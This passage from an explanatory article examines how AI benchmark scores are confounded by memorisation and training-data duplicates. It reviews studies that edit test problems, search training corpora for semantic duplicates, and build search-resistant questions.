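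The mathematics is the same in every version, but the solver has to decode the text first. Golikov and colleagues call this easy for a person with pen and paper, but it can be much harder for a language model, which processes text in fragments of words rather than single letters. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across the grid and 65% when it ran up and down. Answers that exceeded a length limit also counted as wrong, and decoding uses up part of that limit. All the models handled the mild changes fairly well, so the large drops among the open models probably come more from decoding than from weak mathematics.

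A small drop doesn't prove understanding either. Once a model has decoded the text and recovered the original problem, it could recall a memorised answer just as it would for the unaltered version. The two strong results therefore show that GPT-5.4 and Gemini can handle odd formatting, but they don't rule out dependence on familiar problems.

In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues avoided the decoding step by putting several unaltered problems in one prompt and scoring only the last answer. All the open models they tested, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when they saw it alone. Surrounding text can therefore lower a model's score on an identical item, so an evaluator measuring the effect of an edit has to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

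The best evidence on how changing names and numbers affects frontier models is still the 2024 test, in which GPT-4o lost 0.1 points, o1-mini gained 1.5 and o1-preview lost 3.3. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show, but a strong dependence on the original names and numbers would have been visible. Later models are presumably more reliable at school arithmetic, though some may have trained on the GSM-Symbolic questions, which have been public since 2024. It is less clear how much frontier models depend on surface features in difficult problems. Testing this would require problems of similar difficulty with new wording and numbers, and no code to decipher first.

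## What happens when a small edit changes the required solution

A test that changes only names and numbers, as GSM-Symbolic does, can miss a shallow habit. A pupil who multiplies and subtracts whenever a question mentions boxes of pencils will solve every such variant. An evaluator can expose the habit with a structure-changing edit, which keeps the text close to a familiar item but makes the usual method fail. The reversed question about Ana's pencils is an example.

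### A simple and a hard edit of each problem

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made both kinds of edit to the same problems. They chose 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark based on American high school competitions. Twelve annotators, all PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds, wrote two new versions of each problem. The "simple" edit keeps the original method and usually changes only numbers. The "hard" edit is a small change meant to stop the original method from working. The annotators kept both versions as close to the original wording as they could and made sure the answer changed. A second annotator checked every new answer.

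Huang and colleagues measured how similar the texts were by having a model turn each one into a list of numbers, as in the BERT test on stories. For each edited problem, they ranked all 279 originals by similarity and calculated 1/rank for the correct one. The average would be 1 if the correct original always came first. It was 0.995 for simple edits and 0.986 for hard ones, so at least 97% of the hard edits were closest to their own original. A search for leaked test items using this kind of similarity would therefore match both kinds of edit about equally well, even though only the simple edits keep the original solution method.

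All 18 models scored lower on the hard edits than on the originals. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

o1-mini did just as well when the numbers in a problem were changed, so new numbers can't explain its 16-point drop on the hard edits. MetaMath-13B, an older model, did much worse even on simple edits. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set, but only 7% of the simple edits of those problems.

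In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The solver must find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the solver must find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit together, but the one in the middle must also speak second. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three people in order. Any of the ten people could be in the middle, and their two neighbours can speak in either order, so 20 of these ways work and the answer is 20/720 = 1/36.

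Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly stated that the three must sit consecutively, but failed to account for the order and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues asked it the question 20 times. It answered correctly half the time and made this mistake in 30% of its wrong answers.

The original solution still helps here. Three people sit together with probability 1/12, and the middle one speaks second in a third of those cases, so the new answer is 1/12 × 1/3. This hard edit adds a step to the old method instead of replacing it, so the item is only partly new, just as 7 × 59 was for the pupil who had practised 7 × 49.

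### Reliance on the old method, or a harder problem?

The main objection to this design is that the hard edits also make the problems harder. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) criticises them for this reason. Huang and colleagues intended the added difficulty, and their annotators raised the degree of polynomials, made numbers too large for a solver to list every case, or removed a symmetry that had simplified the original. Someone who had never seen the originals would probably also do worse on these versions, so the scores alone don't show that the models relied on the old method where it no longer worked.

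Huang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of memorisation in the models' errors. They inspected 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. They counted an error as memorisation if the model ignored a new condition, applied the old technique without checking that it still worked, or answered the old question. In one case, the original problem asked for all values of *n* and the edited version asked for the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but answered "10 and 13" instead of 10.

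If the 40% estimate is right, memorisation would account for about 22 of the 56 hard edits that o1-mini failed after solving an easier version. Those 22 edits make up 8 percentage points, or half, of its drop. But the inspectors examined only 20 errors, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. They also had to infer the cause of each error, and a person who had never seen the original round-table problem could easily overlook the order of the speakers too.

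A simpler check is to count wrong answers that match the original problem's answer. On hard edits, 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers matched, compared with none of its 14 on simple edits. This suggests that the model sometimes relied on the originals. The count excludes cases where a model applied the old method to new numbers and got a new wrong answer, but it may include a few coincidences.

Huang and colleagues also showed each model the original problem and its solution before asking it to solve the edited version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 58% to 83% on the simple edits and from 39% to 49% on the hard ones. On the hard edits, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had failed before and failed 24 it had solved, so its score did not change. Huang and colleagues think the old solution helped on some problems and misled the model on others. But o1-mini's answers also vary from one attempt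 to the next, as they did with "10 and 13", so some of the 48 changes would have happened without the old solution.

They also tried showing the models a random problem from the same branch of mathematics. On the hard edits, the random problem helped less than the original did for 14 of 15 models. Many of the old solutions evidently contain something useful for the hard version, as the round-table solution does. If they had mostly misled the models, the random problem should have helped more.

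### Keeping the plan and changing the setting

Hao and colleagues made two kinds of change to all 1,051 problems they collected from the Putnam competition, a difficult American mathematics contest for undergraduates. Four versions of each problem only rename the variables, using helpful names, unrelated words, misleading terms or random letters. In a problem about the volume of a buoy, the misleading version calls the volume "surfacearea". The fifth version, which they call a kernel rewrite, changes the setting and the answer but keeps the overall plan of the solution.

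To write the kernel rewrites, OpenAI's o3 broke each official solution into steps and described each in general terms. It then changed a detail of the problem and carried the change through the remaining steps. Hao and colleagues accepted a rewrite only after five o3 judges unanimously approved it twice in a row.

| Model | Original | Renamed variables | Kernel rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.8–75.2% | 63.5% |
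| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8–52.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 21.4–23.0% | 13.8% |

A later test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a sample of the problems gave a similar result. Its score fell from 57% to 33% on the 76 kernel rewrites for which both versions had usable answers.

Hao and colleagues conclude that these models are weakest at carrying a plan over to a new setting. This differs from the weakness that Huang and colleagues looked for, because the old plan still works for a kernel rewrite and a model would be right to stick to it.

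A small edit can also make an item more difficult by making the algebra messier, even when the solution plan stays the same. The original buoy consists of a cylinder and two cones, and the solver must find the best ratio of height to radius, which is (2/5)√5. The rewrite has one cone and a different painted area. The solver still writes down the volume and surface, eliminates a variable and differentiates, but the ratio *x* is now the solution of 15*x*³ − 32*x*² + 96*x* − 128 = 0, or about 1.552.

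Hao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare the difficulty of each rewrite with that of its original, without telling it which was which. It rated 487 rewrites as harder, 27 as easier and 537 as equally difficult. Across the 18 models in the main test, scores fell by an average of 10.0 points on all the problems but only 3.4 on the 537 rated equally difficult. Original scores on those 537 were lower, which left less room to fall, but they also lost a smaller share of their original score, 16% instead of 35%. Greater difficulty therefore probably explains at least half of the drop. On the same 537 problems, the most damaging way of renaming variables lowered scores by 2.0 points, so the additional effect of a new setting looks small.

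Hao and colleagues also tested whether the start of an expert solution would help. They retested four models on altered problems the models had failed after solving the originals, with and without the expert's work up to the first equation. For renamed variables, the models solved 23% to 27% without this help and 35% to 44% with it. For kernel rewrites, they solved 16% without it and 23% with it. Only the improvement for renamed variables was statistically significant, and the researchers infer that failures on kernel rewrites are harder to repair.

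The evidence that the help works differently for kernel rewrites than for renamed variables is weak, because far fewer kernel rewrites were tested. With renamed variables, the models solved 90 problems only with the help and 28 only without it, a ratio of about 3 to 1. For kernel rewrites the numbers were 15 and 6, or 2.5 to 1. These ratios are too close to show a difference. The models also solved 16% to 27% of the problems just by trying again, so many of the original failures were partly bad luck.

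### Edits that make a problem easier

A structure-changing edit can also make a problem easier, in which case added difficulty can't explain a lower score. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made such edits to 97 well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third. Could they all end up the same colour?

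Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to turn maroon, the purple and yellow counts must both reach zero, so their difference must be a multiple of 3 at the start. The same goes for the other colours. But the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can never all become the same colour.

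Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. With that change, each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it reached that answer by going through the old argument and finding no contradiction. That doesn't prove that the chameleons can do it, and a marker who checked only the final answer would miss the flaw. Malek and colleagues found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions to the easier versions. In 22 of them, o1 gave almost exactly the old solution and got the answer wrong.

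Sixty-four of the easier puzzles were also rewritten in a new setting with the same logic. In one, chameleons became football fans, with equal numbers supporting Spurs and Arsenal. If a model does better on the rewritten puzzles, the familiar wording probably caused some of its errors.

| Model | Originals (97) | Easier versions (97) | Easier versions (64) | Easier versions in a new setting (64) |
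|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in the second experiment scored 5 to 19 points higher in the new setting. This is better evidence of misplaced reliance on a familiar problem than the MATH-Perturb scores, because the two versions need the same reasoning. The size of the effect is less certain. o3's 5-point gain is only about three puzzles. The scores in the second experiment may also be too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 18 of 64 originals wrong there, but only 6 of all 97 originals wrong when people marked the answers.

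Longer reasoning does not always prevent the mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an edit to the Fibonacci puzzle, in which a pair of rabbits normally multiplies month after month. The edit makes the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly, but a reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and calculated the usual growth.

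### Do the Phantom Recall variants keep the structure?

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models solved nearly all the originals, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The paper describes the variants as keeping the reasoning structure of the originals while changing details and answers. If that were true, the low scores would be evidence that models fail on items with only surface novelty.

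However, they also say they tried to make the questions "as trivial as possible", and some of their examples remove the original reasoning altogether. In one classic puzzle, three ants start at the corners of a triangle, and each randomly chooses which way to walk along the edges. The ants avoid a collision in only two of the eight combinations of directions, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants go clockwise, so the probability is 0 and there are no combinations to count. Another puzzle normally requires pouring water between jugs to measure four litres. In the variant, one jug already contains four litres, so no pouring is necessary.

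These edits change the problem's structure, much like those of Malek and colleagues, and the low scores are better evidence that the models rely on old solutions than that they are sensitive to surface details. But the edited problems have no version in an unfamiliar setting for comparison, and some of the wording is confusing. The ants in the variant "randomly pick the clockwise direction". GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4, and one model's explanation gave the phrase's meaning as "randomly pick a direction". A careful reader might also assume that the sentence contained a mistake, so "All the ants walk clockwise" would have been a fairer test.

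Some of the other puzzles have several reasonable answers. One asks how a dog crossed a river without a bridge and without getting its fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to limit the possible answers. They changed this one to ask whether it was more likely that the river was frozen or that the dog was bald.

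### Newer models and people on altered riddles

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a similar kind of edit and gave people the same questions. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which can be explained just by counting the days.

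| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did significantly worse on the altered riddles than on the originals. Added difficulty can't explain the drop, because the altered riddles were easier for people. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't needed. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest and got 91% right across both versions.

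The test partly measures first reactions, because Fascendini and colleagues tested the models without extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation. The question "How is that possible?" also encourages readers to look for a trick, although most people did not.

A model could also have learned to answer riddles as if they contained a trick, without having memorised any particular one. To test whether the models had memorised specific riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways, but recalling the old answer would produce this pattern.

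## How often training data contain the same problem in other words

Editing test items gives only indirect evidence of what a model saw in training. When a developer publishes the training data, researchers can search them for the test items. But Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that matching strings of words is not enough. They had a language model reword benchmark questions and try again whenever a string filter still detected the result. One GSM8K question begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and the reworded version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day".

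Llama 2 13B, an open model, scored 28.7% on GSM8K before training on the reworded questions and 95.3% afterwards. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. This was an extreme case, because the model trained on reworded versions of the whole test and went through the MMLU questions 16 times.

Yang and colleagues also searched public training data. They retrieved the examples most similar to each test item and asked GPT-4 whether any was the same problem. They found matches for 18.9% of the 164 programming exercises in HumanEval in a 4 GB sample of The Stack, a collection of public code, and for 12.8% in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises that an OpenAI model had written. The CodeAlpaca matches could have arisen without copying from the benchmark, since a model that writes beginners' exercises will probably produce familiar ones, such as adding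 the numbers from 1 to n.

In a GSM8K test question, Emil is a given age now, and when he turns 24, he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In a question from GSM8K's training set, Diane turns 30, and the problem is otherwise the same. These items are isomorphic, and Spiesberger and colleagues' definition of a semantic duplicate includes such pairs.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

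Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of the general text used to train Olmo 3 and all the data for its later fine-tuning, about 260 GB in total. They looked for duplicates of 257 short Python exercises from a benchmark called MBPP and 468 Codeforces problems. A training example counted as a duplicate if it posed the same task or a more general one, but not if it solved only part of the test item. For example, one MBPP exercise is to check whether two lists share any elements. A training example whose task is to list the shared elements is a duplicate, because anyone who can produce that list can see whether it is empty.

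The search started with embeddings, lists of numbers like those that Huang and colleagues used to compare texts. The similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Similarity alone could not identify duplicates. Almost no pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, and even above 0.8 only 60% to 85% were. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Flash check whether up to 100 of each test item's closest matches were duplicates, and had Gemini 3 Pro recheck the ones Flash accepted. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the Codeforces problems.

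They compared Gemini 3 Flash's judgments with people's on a sample of pairs. It missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training problem was more general, and 17% of such MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted none of the unrelated Codeforces pairs and 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs.

An item counts as duplicated if the judge accepts any one of its 100 candidates, so even a low rate of false matches can inflate the share of duplicated items. If the judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated candidates independently, 99% of items with no real duplicate would still appear to have one (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). The recheck should have removed many false matches, but the results for the single closest match, 90% for MBPP and 28% for Codeforces, are less affected by them. The true share for Codeforces could be well below 76%. It could also be higher, because the judge missed some duplicates and the search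 left out 99% of the general text.

String matching would probably have caught few of the duplicate pairs, because the two texts in most pairs are worded differently. Filtering by Olmo 3's developers had missed even exact copies. About half of the 1,000 logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark appeared word for word in the data for the model's last training stage. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to the copies.

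### Most duplicates pose a different question

Spiesberger and colleagues later had a language model sort all 1,150 confirmed Codeforces pairs and 1,200 of the MBPP pairs by how the two texts were related.

| Training example compared with test item | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Same problem, reworded | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same problem in another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
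| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only 27% of the Codeforces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs therefore contain the same problem, in the same or different words. The roughly 310 such Codeforces pairs cover at most two-thirds of the 468 test problems, and probably fewer, since some pairs may share a test problem.

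Most of the other pairs share a method. The test item is still new only on the surface if the solver can easily recognise that method, but in some pairs it is harder to recognise. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same program solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but the solver has to think of this conversion. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed at a similar step when nobody told them that the fortress story was relevant.

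The judge's instructions for Codeforces were also looser than the definition suggests. The first criterion was whether seeing the training problem could help solve the test problem, and the criterion for the recheck was whether it gave significant insight into a major part of the solution. A training problem can meet both criteria and still leave a good deal of the solution to work out.

A duplicate may not contain a correct solution, since the judge compared only the tasks. The match for an exercise on the volume of a sphere is a C function that divides 4 by 3 as whole numbers and gets 1, which makes the volume a quarter too small. In a Codeforces problem, Bob tries to limit how many cakes Alice eats, but the program in the matching training example has him help her eat as many as possible.

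### How the definition changes the count

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for solutions instead of questions. They scored each pair of programs for similarity from 0 to 100, using the higher of a text comparison and a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names. A program that checks whether all numbers in a list are different scored 93 against one called "is_simple(graph)", because both compare the length of a list with its length after removing repeats.

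| Search | What counts as a match | HumanEval | MBPP | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 4 GB of The Stack | Same problem in other words | 18.9% | – | – |
| Riddell and colleagues, 60 GB of The Stack | Solution with a score of 100 | 18.9% | 20.8% | – |
| Riddell and colleagues, 60 GB of The Stack | Solution with a score above 80 | 63.4% | – | – |
| Spiesberger and colleagues, closest match in Olmo 3 data | Task whose solution also solves the item | – | 90% | 28% |
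| Spiesberger and colleagues, 100 closest matches | Task whose solution also solves the item | – | 100% | 76% |

These searches used different data, so the definition accounts for only part of the differences in their results. But when Riddell and colleagues accepted less similar programs as matches, their HumanEval result more than tripled on the same data.

MBPP's 100% also depends on counting very simple exercises, such as picking out the even numbers in a list. In *TRACER*, Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) exclude tasks that involve only basic operations. They argue that such tasks appear in tutorials everywhere, so finding one in the training data is poor evidence that benchmark material leaked. This is a good reason to leave them out of a count of leaks, but a count of superficially novel items should include them because exercises this common are hardly new to the model.

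Di and colleagues also had people grade 540 pairs of programming tasks that an embedding search had marked as similar. About 5% were functionally identical and 20% were minor variants. Another 24% had different goals but shared their core logic, and 51% were unrelated. The result of a yes-or-no count therefore depends on whether the pairs with shared logic are counted as the same problem.

Some developers use a narrower rule. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small language models, counts a fine-tuning example only if it matches a benchmark item in both meaning and what it tests. It excludes related examples constructed independently. *GLAN-QnA-KR* (2026) compared 20,000 of its 303,000 machine-written Korean questions with seven test sets and found no sign of an unusual number of close paraphrases. A search for close paraphrases would miss most of the Codeforces pairs in Olmo 3's data, because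 their problem statements differ.

### Whether duplicates raise scores

Riddell and colleagues found that StarCoderBase, a model trained on The Stack, solved 72% of the MBPP exercises whose solutions most resembled its training data and 22% of those whose solutions resembled it least. Even if common exercises are easier, that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because two families of models trained on other data generally did worse on the exercises whose solutions StarCoderBase had seen than on the rest.

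To test the effect directly, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on new versions of half the items in each benchmark, then tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked answers. The benchmarks were MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR. In MuSR's murder mysteries, the model must identify which of two suspects is guilty. A program generates each mystery from a diagram of facts, so the researchers could produce a different story with the same facts. They also trained the model on texts that had similar embeddings to the benchmark items but were not duplicates, and tested it on a control benchmark from a related field.

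| | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| After duplicates, same half | 85.7–87.5% | 28.0–39.2% | 55.1% |
| After duplicates, other half | 86.0–87.9% | 28.4–36.8% | 53.6% |
| After exact copies, same half | 87.9% | 48.4% | 63.0% |
| After exact copies, other half | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| After similar texts that were not duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |
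| Control, before training | 28.3% | 50.1% | 55.3% |
| Control, after duplicates | 28.3–29.8% | 49.3–50.7% | 67.0% |

Spiesberger and colleagues call the result on MuSR shallow generalization, meaning that the model improved on items like those it trained on but not on other tests of a similar ability. Scores rose by about 20 points on both halves, so training on a duplicate of a mystery gave the model no extra help with that mystery. The model had evidently learned how to solve this kind of mystery. The same program generates all the mysteries, using facts about the suspects' means, motive and opportunity, so the half without duplicates in training probably differed from the training items mostly on the surface.

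With MBPP, however, the score on the control, HumanEval, rose by 12 points, more than the 7 to 9 points on MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that their duplicates were varied enough to teach something more general. Claude had written alternative solutions with a comment above each line, so the model may simply have become better at Python. The smaller gains are uncertain because the untrained model's scores on the two halves already differed by 6 points.

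On ZebraLogic, rewording alone gave the best result, raising the score on the same half from 36.9% to 39.2%. Combining rewording with shuffled clues and new categories lowered the score to 28.0%. Exact copies did help, so the model could learn from ZebraLogic puzzles, but the same logic in another form was not enough, at least with this training method.

The controls are too weak to establish that the gains were shallow. MuSR's control, True Detective, is so hard that Olmo 3's 28% is probably close to guessing, and a modest improvement in reasoning might not show up. ZebraLogic's control consists of school science questions, which have little in common with logic puzzles. The model did improve on HumanEval, the closest control of the three.

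### Training with the estimated natural rate

These experiments used far more duplicates than ordinary training data contain. To estimate a realistic amount, Spiesberger and colleagues took random samples from the 0.1% of training texts most similar to each MBPP exercise. On average, 40% of the sampled texts were duplicates, which corresponds to 4 in 10,000 training texts.

This estimate is probably too high. If each of the 257 exercises matched 4 in 10,000 texts and few texts matched more than one exercise, about a tenth of the training data would duplicate some MBPP exercise. That is hard to believe of a collection made up mostly of web pages. The rate also applies only to simple programming tasks. Codeforces problems had far fewer duplicates, and MuSR had none.

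Spiesberger and colleagues nevertheless used MuSR to test the effect of this rate, because its mysteries were new to Olmo 3. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. The table compares models trained for ten passes through the data, with and without the duplicates.

| Model | Duplicated half, without → with | Other half, without → with |
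|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5% → 69.4% | 51.0% → 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4% → 73.6% | 59.0% → 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3% → 77.6% | 63.3% → 74.7% |

The gains were 13 to 17 points on the duplicated half and 10 to 11 on the other half. All are statistically significant, although the test does not account for differences between training runs. After only five passes, the duplicates had made no clear difference to Olmo 3.

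The estimates for the other half have changed considerably between versions. The February 2026 version gave a gain of 5.6 points for Olmo 3 and none for Qwen3. An intermediate version, *soft contamination*, on co-author Gavin Leech's website, gives 13 to 19 points. The gain on duplicated items is therefore better established than the gain on the rest of the benchmark.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text that included copies of the MATH test. Their scores rose through memorisation, not generalisation. These results do not contradict those on MuSR, because the models had at most 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and saw exact copies.

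The effect of a duplicate also depends on when the model sees it. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025) reports that models with up to 1.6 billion parameters could forget test items they had seen 144 times. This happened when the training data exceeded five times the amount recommended by the Chinchilla scaling laws, a guide to matching data to model size. Olmo 3 7B trained on about 6 trillion tokens, roughly 40 times the recommended amount. Duplicates in its general training text may therefore have had little lasting effect on individual answers, although a model can forget a text and still retain a method that appeared in many others. Duplicates in the fine-tuning data probably matter more because the model sees them last. Spiesberger and colleagues found such duplicates for both MBPP and Codeforces.

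They conclude that rising benchmark scores reflect both real improvement and a growing supply of material that resembles the tests. They call the gains "confounded (and so partially shallow)", but not "illusory". The experiments don't show how large each part is, especially for frontier models, which are much bigger than the tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Frontier models also train on more text, some of which developers reword to produce more training material, so their data probably contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's.

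## Whether a question that cannot be looked up is structurally new

When evaluators can't search a model's training data, as Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's, they can use search-resistant questions, which a capable person can't answer by looking them up. If someone skilled searches the web and doesn't find the answer, it is probably not in the training data either, and a model that answers correctly has presumably worked the answer out.

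A question can have a familiar structure even if its answer cannot be looked up. The answer to the pencil problem with 48,317 boxes of 9,264 pencils is probably not on any web page, so the problem is search-resistant, but it has only surface novelty.

### New answers from published methods

Research problems can have the same weakness. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 theoretical physics problems from specialists for *TheoPhysEval*. Each answer had to be easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors used calculations they had never bothered to publish. More often, they changed some parameters of a problem from one of their recent papers, so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems and estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less.

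One problem asks for the Page time of a black hole, roughly the moment when the entropy of its radiation stops growing, in a four-dimensional model. The answer was new, but the method was already in a paper that solved a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, rewrite its equations for four dimensions, and write a program to solve them, taking care at the endpoints, where the equations are hard to solve numerically. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem.

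Chandra and colleagues gave the problems to five AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to run programs. Each agent tried every problem once with web search and once without.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
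| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Web search made little difference, although many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature that the prompts did not include. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of that literature. The models may instead have derived some of the formulas, and with one attempt per problem, gaps of three to five problems could be due to chance. But the inference is plausible, and if it is right, keeping an answer unpublished does little to make the method unfamiliar to the models.

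Some of the mistakes resemble those models make on altered puzzles. With web search, Gemini and GLM applied the five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional black hole without adapting them. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting values from a published paper instead of those in the prompt, a mistake it did not make when it couldn't search.

No agent solved a problem that gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues say that its solution involves some play on the terms in the prompt. The failures may therefore have more to do with wording than with physics, and they don't establish that this problem, unlike the others, needed a new idea.

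### Questions that experts can answer

Another way to check whether a question can be answered by searching is to give it to people with web access. David Rein and colleagues called their science benchmark GPQA "Google-proof". Experts with PhDs answered 65% of the questions correctly, while skilled non-experts got 34% right even with web access, according to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

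Each question has four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the non-experts knew or found the answers to only about 12% of the questions, and the experts to about 53%. Web access was a poor substitute for training in the subject.

But the experts' success counts against structural novelty. A chemist who can answer a chemistry question most likely uses a method that chemists already know, much as the physicists in Chi, Feltovich and Glaser's study recognised that a problem was about conservation of energy. A non-expert may fail even if the method is on the web, because they don't know what to search for or can't tell that a page about a different molecule applies.

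For someone searching in an unfamiliar field, the reference set is effectively whatever they can find and understand in the time available. A language model trained on textbooks and papers from every science has a much larger set, which makes it more like the expert in this respect. GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, GPQA's 198 hardest questions. That is strong evidence of scientific knowledge and skill, but it doesn't show that the model can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems.

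### Questions that earlier models failed

Test writers can also use the models as a filter. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, gathered 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. They required questions to be original, precise, unambiguous and resistant to simple lookup. They also tried each question on leading language models before submission and rejected any the models could answer. Reviewers with graduate-level training then gave feedback on the remaining questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final ones. After publication, Phan and colleagues invited the public to report errors.

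The filter removes some questions whose answers people can't find online, because a model that knows the method can often solve them. However, it can't distinguish a question that needs a new method from one that depends on an obscure fact or a long calculation. It can also raise the share of faulty questions in a benchmark. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter then rejects 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer to them doesn't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%, and the reviewers have to find them.

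Passing the filter also shows only that the models of that time got the question wrong. A later model may have learned the method, which would make the same question routine for it.

Phan and colleagues published the 2,500 questions but kept a further set private. A much higher score on the public set than on the private one would suggest that a model had memorised answers. Similar scores on both would not show that the questions have new structures, because a private question can follow a familiar template, as Angulo and colleagues point out.

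### FrontierMath

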